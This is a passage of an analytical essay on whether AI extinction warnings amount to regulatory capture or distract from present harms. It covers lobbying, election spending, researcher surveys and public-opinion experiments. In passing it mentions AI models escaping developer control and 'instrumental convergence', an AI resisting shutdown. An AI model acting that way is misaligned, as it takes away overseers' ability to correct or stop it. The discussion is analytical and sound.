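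Amodei replied a week later by pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

The second point is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could want many startups that build apps on Claude, which are its customers, and still want no startups that train their own models, which are its competitors. But the law's revenue threshold exempts both kinds, and Sacks's accusation doesn't explain why a company trying to suppress startups would support such a law. His case would have been stronger if he had accused Anthropic of supporting rules it already followed.

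### Overriding the states

Most companies have put more effort into getting rid of state rules than into getting new ones. A national law that overrides state laws on the same subject is called federal pre-emption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely pre-empts state laws without replacing them with federal rules. An industry is most willing to accept federal rules when it fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one.

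In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the freeze in the New York Times and called for federal transparency rules instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill, and the Institute for Law & AI expected that any new version would need to include some substantive federal AI policy to win enough Democratic votes.

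OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed such policies in June 2026, eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than how risks would be measured or who would assess them. Anthropic wanted the government to require independent safety tests for powerful models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own plan. Anthropic (2026) also proposed that the rules apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

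A weak national law that cancels stronger state laws would benefit the industry in the way Stigler described. But it would help small companies as well as large ones, and talk of extinction is a poor way to get it, because frightened legislators tend to want more regulation. A company that mainly wanted a weak law would have done better to keep its researchers quiet about the risk. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to congressional sources who spoke to Semafor, a bipartisan safety bill had gained momentum after Coxon's resignation.

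### The election money

In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of political committees called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). NOTUS found that Brockman and his wife each gave the same amount.

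Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First works with one committee that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a few Anthropic employees also contributed to the Republican committee.

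The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, of which $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing him. One network, which OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund, spent heavily against Bores, who wrote a law that exempts small developers. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI may not agree with every use of it, but people trying to capture regulation by spreading fear would not normally attack politicians who respond to that fear.

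AI companies, executives and investors had given political groups over $180 million by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The spending achieved little in the November elections. The AI committees' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) calculated that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

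The table compares two companies whose leaders have warned of extinction with two firms whose leaders have dismissed the idea.

| Firm | Warned of extinction? | SB 1047 | Federal pre-emption | Election money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed | Wanted relief from state bills | Brockman and his wife: $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Cautiously favourable after changes | Only with a strong federal law, though a later draft was weaker | $20 million to Public First |
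| Meta | No | Opposed | In favour | Set up its own committees |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No | Opposed | In favour | Its founders: $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 |

OpenAI has lobbied much more like Meta than like Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that, like many companies, it wants to avoid regulation. Critics can fairly call this hypocritical after Altman's warnings, but it is close to the opposite of asking for burdensome rules. Anthropic has more often supported laws that bind it, so the charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against Anthropic. But the exemptions in those laws are the best evidence in its defence.

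### Anthropic's leaked bill

That defence became harder to make on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and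 the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft never tells the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would inspect the companies, but nobody would license the evaluators, and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Anthropic had used to show its good faith. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim gave Anthropic credit for better provisions on security and on AI systems that escape or automate AI research.

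The draft does little to support Sacks's accusation, because cheap audits and a government that can hardly block anything would not hinder a startup. It is good evidence, though, that Anthropic protects its own interests. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that it feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That fight gave Anthropic an honest reason to want judges involved. Its dislike of early intervention also predates the dispute, since it objected in 2024 to punishment before any harm had occurred. But if the danger is extinction, a law that allows intervention only once harm is imminent may allow it too late.

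Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only translated existing proposals into legal language and left out things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the part about state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered that a bill shows legislators what a company is asking for, so the omissions mattered.

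In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. On December 7, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reprinted a long post by Amodei in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). In the post, he conceded that the leaked text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its override of state laws was too broad. He also promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states.

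### The open-source argument

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, made a more specific accusation in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. The same month, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

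Meta, LeCun's employer, gave away its Llama models and so had an interest in this argument, but the argument is good regardless of anyone's motives. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, anyone can copy and modify the model. The developer can't switch off the copies, monitor their use or take them back. A law that requires these controls may only be expensive for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it makes open release impossible.

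The first version of SB 1047 had this problem because it required developers to be able to shut down their models and held them responsible for versions that other people had modified. Legislators later limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. A developer could still have faced a lawsuit over a cheaper modification, which may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

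Exemptions for small companies don't solve this. A university or startup may depend on a large model that Meta or Mistral gives away. If a law stops Meta from releasing its models, the startup loses its free model and may have to rent one from OpenAI or Anthropic, even though it is exempt. Ng and LeCun were right about this, and people who cite size thresholds to rebut the capture claim often miss it.

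The same facts also support regulation. If an open model could help someone make a bioweapon, nobody could recall it after release, so the burden on open models would be part of how the law prevents harm. Whether that burden is worth it depends on how dangerous the models are. The argument is also much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company can publish a safety plan and report incidents while still giving its models away.

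### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

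Companies that agree to make less of something can charge more for it, so the subscribers' fear is reasonable. Their legal claim looks harder to prove, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough. Companies may also lobby together for laws that hurt their competitors, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The subscribers would therefore need to show that the companies agreed among themselves to hold back, not just that they asked the government to make them do so.

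A formal exemption could allow such an agreement. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. Their suspicion makes sense, since a narrow exemption for safety could grow into a wider one. But OpenAI is willing to go ahead without an exemption, which makes a joint plot less likely.

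Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has an obvious reason to favour a slowdown, which makes it harder for others to overtake. Yet Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and a limit on AI that builds its own successors would restrict whichever company was closest to having it. Karpf objects to letting any of these companies set the pace, which is a good reason to give the job to a government whether or not Amodei is sincere.

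## Surveys: what AI researchers believe about extinction

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers fear extinction, though usually less strongly than Coxon or Hubinger. The typical respondent puts the chance at about 5%. If AI companies had invented this fear to sell their products, researchers with nothing to sell should mostly not share it. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few companies, but much weaker evidence that 5% is the right number.

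### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the final version of the paper in October 2025.

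The team asked about catastrophe in several ways and gave some of the wordings to different random groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who got the plainest wording.

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 9% |
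| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Grace said in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* that the exact percentage mattered less than the fact that most researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that AI destroys humanity.

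Headlines reported this result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the survey's plainest question had no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for everyone dying within a decade. The median researcher in 2023 was far less worried than Hubinger, so the survey supports the one-sentence statement much better than it supports his figure.

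Researchers were also worried before AI companies had much to sell. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups of experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they weren't typical researchers. AI Impacts' first survey, conducted in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, is better evidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 352 respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. They weren't especially convinced by the usual arguments for the risk. Half of them put the chance that the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct at 40% or less.

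The median was 5% again in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, although another team got 2% with a similar question. It was still 5% in late 2023, after ChatGPT, the moratorium letter and the extinction statement. If that publicity had been spreading fear among researchers, the median should have risen. But 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the median could stay the same even if their opinions changed a good deal.

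In September 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In 2022, respondents thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date had already moved up to 2047.

AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023, when survey respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). But the two surveys asked different questions, and a person can want slower progress because of hacking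 or unemployment without expecting human extinction.

### Wording, averages and missing answers

The last row of the AI Impacts table is suspect. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the median for the general question. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind, which is easier to believe than an abstract possibility.

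Wording affects the dates just as much. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better than humans, the answer was 17 years away. When they named some years and asked for probabilities, the answer was 34 years away. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task about 70 years before they could do every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Other surveys have similar problems. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, says the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter who checked the underlying report thinks the post misreported the answers.

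Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about how AI Impacts had framed its questions, including one from a participant who regretted taking part. The complaints are fair about the exact numbers, but wording alone seems unlikely to have produced a median of 5% on three different questions if most researchers thought the risk was practically zero.

The mean is higher than the median because a few very high answers raise it. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median describes a typical researcher and ignores how extreme the others are. The mean suits someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, but it gives a lot of influence to people who may have misread the question or enjoy being alarming. Very few researchers put the risk near 16%, the figure some campaigners quote as what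 researchers believe.

Non-response is a more serious problem. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried might not have bothered to open the survey. Self-selection can have enormous effects. When the survey's organisers asked the audience nearly the same question before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the median answer was about 50%. AI Impacts tried to avoid self-selection in the survey by paying participants and telling them little about the subject in advance.

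Christiano asked the commenter how large the bias could plausibly be, and it's possible to work out an answer. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. If they make up a share *r* of the replies, their share of all the researchers contacted is

p = r / (k − (k − 1) × r)

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, the range of 38% to 51% falls to between 23% and 35%. If they were five times as likely, it falls to between 11% and 17%. So serious worry could be a minority view, but even with a very large non-response bias, more than one researcher in ten would hold it. The bias might also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

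### Who chose the questions

Critics can fairly point out that AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and that the Washington Examiner describes Grace as a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute. The team has published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open code, so anyone can check the calculations. But checking them wouldn't reveal bias in the choice of questions, where the team's interests would matter most.

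O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They wanted to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers thought. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of answers by hand. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the answers suggest they are not.

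The two surveys conflict less than that conclusion suggests. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most have fire insurance. A researcher can likewise put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about false information. In the AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also compares the surveys' response rates, and the London survey's was only 4%.

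Still, the London survey is useful evidence for the distraction claim. If researchers mostly name other worries when asked an open-ended question, newspapers that cover extinction more than other AI risks do not reflect researchers' priorities.

### What Field found about knowledge and worry

If warnings were a form of marketing, industry researchers should be more worried than academics. Alexander uses the AI Impacts results to argue that academics are just as afraid. But the overall figures don't show this, because they combine the two groups, and many people who publish at the big conferences work for technology companies.

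*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared people in industry, academics and AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published conference papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. People in industry were slightly less worried than academics, which is the opposite of what the sales claim predicts.

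Field's percentages imply that only 14 respondents worked in industry and seven or eight in AI safety, so the difference between industry and academia could easily be chance. The safety researchers' answers differ too much from the rest to be chance, but most of these researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

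Field's best-known result is that 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to a step in the extinction argument, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist shutdown. Respondents who knew the least about such concepts were also the least worried. Field thinks better explanations of the basic concepts would help, which makes sense if sceptics are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments.

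But people who find a subject silly don't usually study it. Most people who dismiss astrology know little about it, and teaching them more wouldn't make them believe in it. The worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too. A single survey can't show whether learning about AI risk makes people worry or whether people who already worry read more about it.

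### Experts against superforecasters

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether studying the arguments would change sceptics' minds. In an earlier tournament, AI experts had rated the risk of extinction much higher than superforecasters did. The institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. According to its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

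Those sceptics can't have been unconcerned merely because nobody had explained the problem to them. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100 at roughly 90%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and about how much evidence people should demand before believing a claim as extreme as extinction.

Experts and superforecasters now also give similar dates. In spring 2026 the institute asked both groups when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

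It isn't clear whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more trust about extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors involved. Someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing how governments behave in a crisis or how hard it is to make a bioweapon. Superforecasters are used to combining that sort of evidence, but they have been poor at predicting AI.

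In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. Todd worries about AI risk himself, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. These results count against critics who treat whatever an AI executive predicts as hype.

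The forecasters' mistakes were about what AI can do, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction in the same way. A superforecaster who underestimated the pace of progress may still be right that people will keep control of AI. But anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on having several more decades to prepare should now raise it.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same kind of work, but their estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Bengio put the chance that AI turns out catastrophic at 20% in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10% to 20% and LeCun at less than 0.01%. Bengio's estimate is more than 2,000 times LeCun's, though they may not have been estimating exactly the same outcome.

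Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all had money at stake. Google bought Hinton's startup in 2013 and employed him for ten years, until he left so that he could speak freely. He was also an early investor in the AI company Cohere, so strict regulation could cost him money. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which a software company bought in 2020. He now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI and depends partly on donors who fear extinction, including Tallinn. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused other companies of attempting regulatory capture, and his own company is betting that today's language models are a dead end.

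LeCun's opinion suits his business very well, since a founder who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to call them dangerous. Bengio's suits his fundraising, while Hinton's suits his interests least, so Hinton is the most credible of the three when he says what he believes. None of this helps much in judging the size of the risk, because LeCun was trying to talk Musk out of his fears in 2014, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed only after decades of building neural networks.

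Agreement among experts is most convincing when they have measured what they agree about. Geologists agree about the age of a rock because several dating methods give the same result. AI researchers have no such measurement of extinction risk, so even if they all said 5%, that would be a shared guess. The disagreement among these three suggests that a deep understanding of neural networks isn't enough to settle the question.

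Their opinions should still affect how confident an outsider is. Suppose you are 90% sure that LeCun is right, and think that otherwise the risk is about 17.5%, midway between Hinton's estimate and Bengio's:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 17.5% ≈ 1.8%

You would end up near LeCun's number only if you were almost certain that the other two were wrong. But a weakness of this method is that a high enough figure can raise the estimate noticeably even when you give it little weight. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9%, and giving him a 2% chance of being right would add about two percentage points. You can't decide how much weight he deserves by counting experts, so you eventually have to look at the arguments and at what AI systems do.

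## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In the largest experiments so far, people who heard warnings of extinction cared no less about present harms than people who hadn't heard them. This is evidence against the distraction claim, but critics mostly worry about what legislators, editors and donors do, and there is much less evidence about them. There is even less on whether the warnings bring AI companies any money.

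### The argument step by step

The distraction claim usually appears as a sentence or two in an opinion piece. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as an argument whose steps can be checked separately. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves; lets companies steer public debate towards the future; and leads politicians to propose laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The conclusion is that if it does all this, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

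Swoboda and colleagues doubt every step of this argument. They credit ChatGPT with the rise in investment and point out that more money for AI could also pay for work on its current problems. They argue that executives were prominent in policy discussions because they were already rich and powerful, noting that tobacco and energy executives dominated such discussions while playing down the dangers.

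Companies also discuss present harms. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that its contracts stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be surprising if the company wanted those risks widely discussed. Politicians have acted on present harms too. California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

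Swoboda and colleagues also reject the final step because attention isn't always fixed, and someone who starts worrying about extinction may begin to worry about other AI risks too. They concede that some trade-offs could exist, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction.

These objections leave the distraction claim unproven, but they don't disprove it. A lack of evidence that warnings raise investment doesn't prove that they don't. The examples are also open to dispute. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but only after California's legislature had spent months on it, and nobody knows how legislators would otherwise have used that time.

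### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

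One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

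| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
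| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not generally make people less worried about present harms. Six of the seven differences for present harms were towards more worry, though most were small enough to be due to chance. In the June experiment, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

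The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The fall was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. This fits the distraction claim, but the result didn't recur in June. A rough calculation from the published June figures gives a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points. So the headlines may have distracted people slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

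Some defenders have overstated this result. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The post does make a good point in the study's favour, which is that Hoes described the existential threat as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had was probably against the people her results helped.

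The experiments also don't test much of what critics worry about. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years. Ratings also don't measure competition for policymakers' time. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a senator has to divide limited time between them.

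The differences in the table compare people who read extinction headlines with a control group that read no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes the place of another story, which might have been about facial recognition. The differences therefore don't include what readers would have learned from the story that was dropped.

### Whether warnings move the blame

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make a slightly different claim in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* They argue that panic about AI makes many separate products look like one independent agent, which draws attention away from the companies responsible for them. Even protesters who hate the industry, they argue, can reinforce its hype this way. If they are right, people who read about AI catastrophe would blame developers less for ordinary failures.

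Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, happened to test something close to this. They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Before and after reading it, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by how much they were to blame in short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

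The packet worked in some respects, since participants afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But they blamed developers about as much as before. The data were about three times more likely if that blame hadn't changed than if it had, which is only modest evidence, and the result for blaming the AI itself was inconclusive. Participants also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms afterwards, as Luccioni and LaCroix might expect, though the evidence for that was weak too. The experiment can't settle much because it had 97 participants and no control group.

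In the main part of the study, another 718 people read descriptions of chatbots or recommendation systems. Some descriptions said that the software "thinks", while others avoided such words. The wording made little or no difference to most of the readers' opinions, which is more awkward for critics who object to such language about AI.

### What newspapers and governments paid attention to

Extinction does not seem to have crowded out other AI dangers in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, while 50.6% covered social harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms such as discrimination and privacy violations.

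Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter of the share that mentioned existential risk. That supports the complaint in *The AI Con* about carbon emissions, although it doesn't show that one subject displaced the other. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and much less about the environment (0.7% against 2.4%).

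These percentages are approximate. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from collecting about three quarters of the articles they wanted, and an AI model did most of the sorting and made some mistakes. Counting articles also gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The 7.2% is an average over almost three years, so the share could have been much higher for a few weeks in mid-2023.

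*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives critics slightly more support. It found that coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without explaining them. Readers of such articles learn that AI is dangerous but not whom it has hurt. This vagueness could weaken pressure on companies even in articles that never mention extinction.

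For government, the best count comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It uses an AI model's classification of 684 federal documents about AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. A document counted as detailed if it described specific measures against a risk instead of just mentioning it.

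| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents covering it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The central fear in the extinction argument, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many and privacy in almost five times as many. Critics can fairly point out that environmental harm is at the bottom of the table, with only two documents covering it in any detail. They can also note that dangerous capabilities get more mentions than discrimination, although the dangerous capabilities category includes those that people could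 misuse.

Neither count shows what would have happened without the warnings. Perhaps a hundred federal documents would have mentioned the environment if nobody had talked about extinction. The collection goes back to 2020, so a researcher could check whether the share of documents that mention discrimination fell after the 2023 extinction statement, compared with the share for a subject unrelated to AI. A similar count of committee hearings would be better, because hearings take up legislators' time and bills often don't.

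Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk narrow the policies governments consider, and that fear of extinction leads towards centralised control. Extinction warnings could plausibly distract from present harms in this way, but the paper's evidence is three manifesto-like texts, one each from Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and DAIR. These texts show what those three want, not how legislators spend their time.

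Some of the best recent evidence against a strong distraction effect comes from Luccioni and LaCroix's own account. They report that New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction, and that opposition to data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterms. Governments acted on a present harm in a year when AI extinction risk was front-page news.

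### How far a warning moves belief

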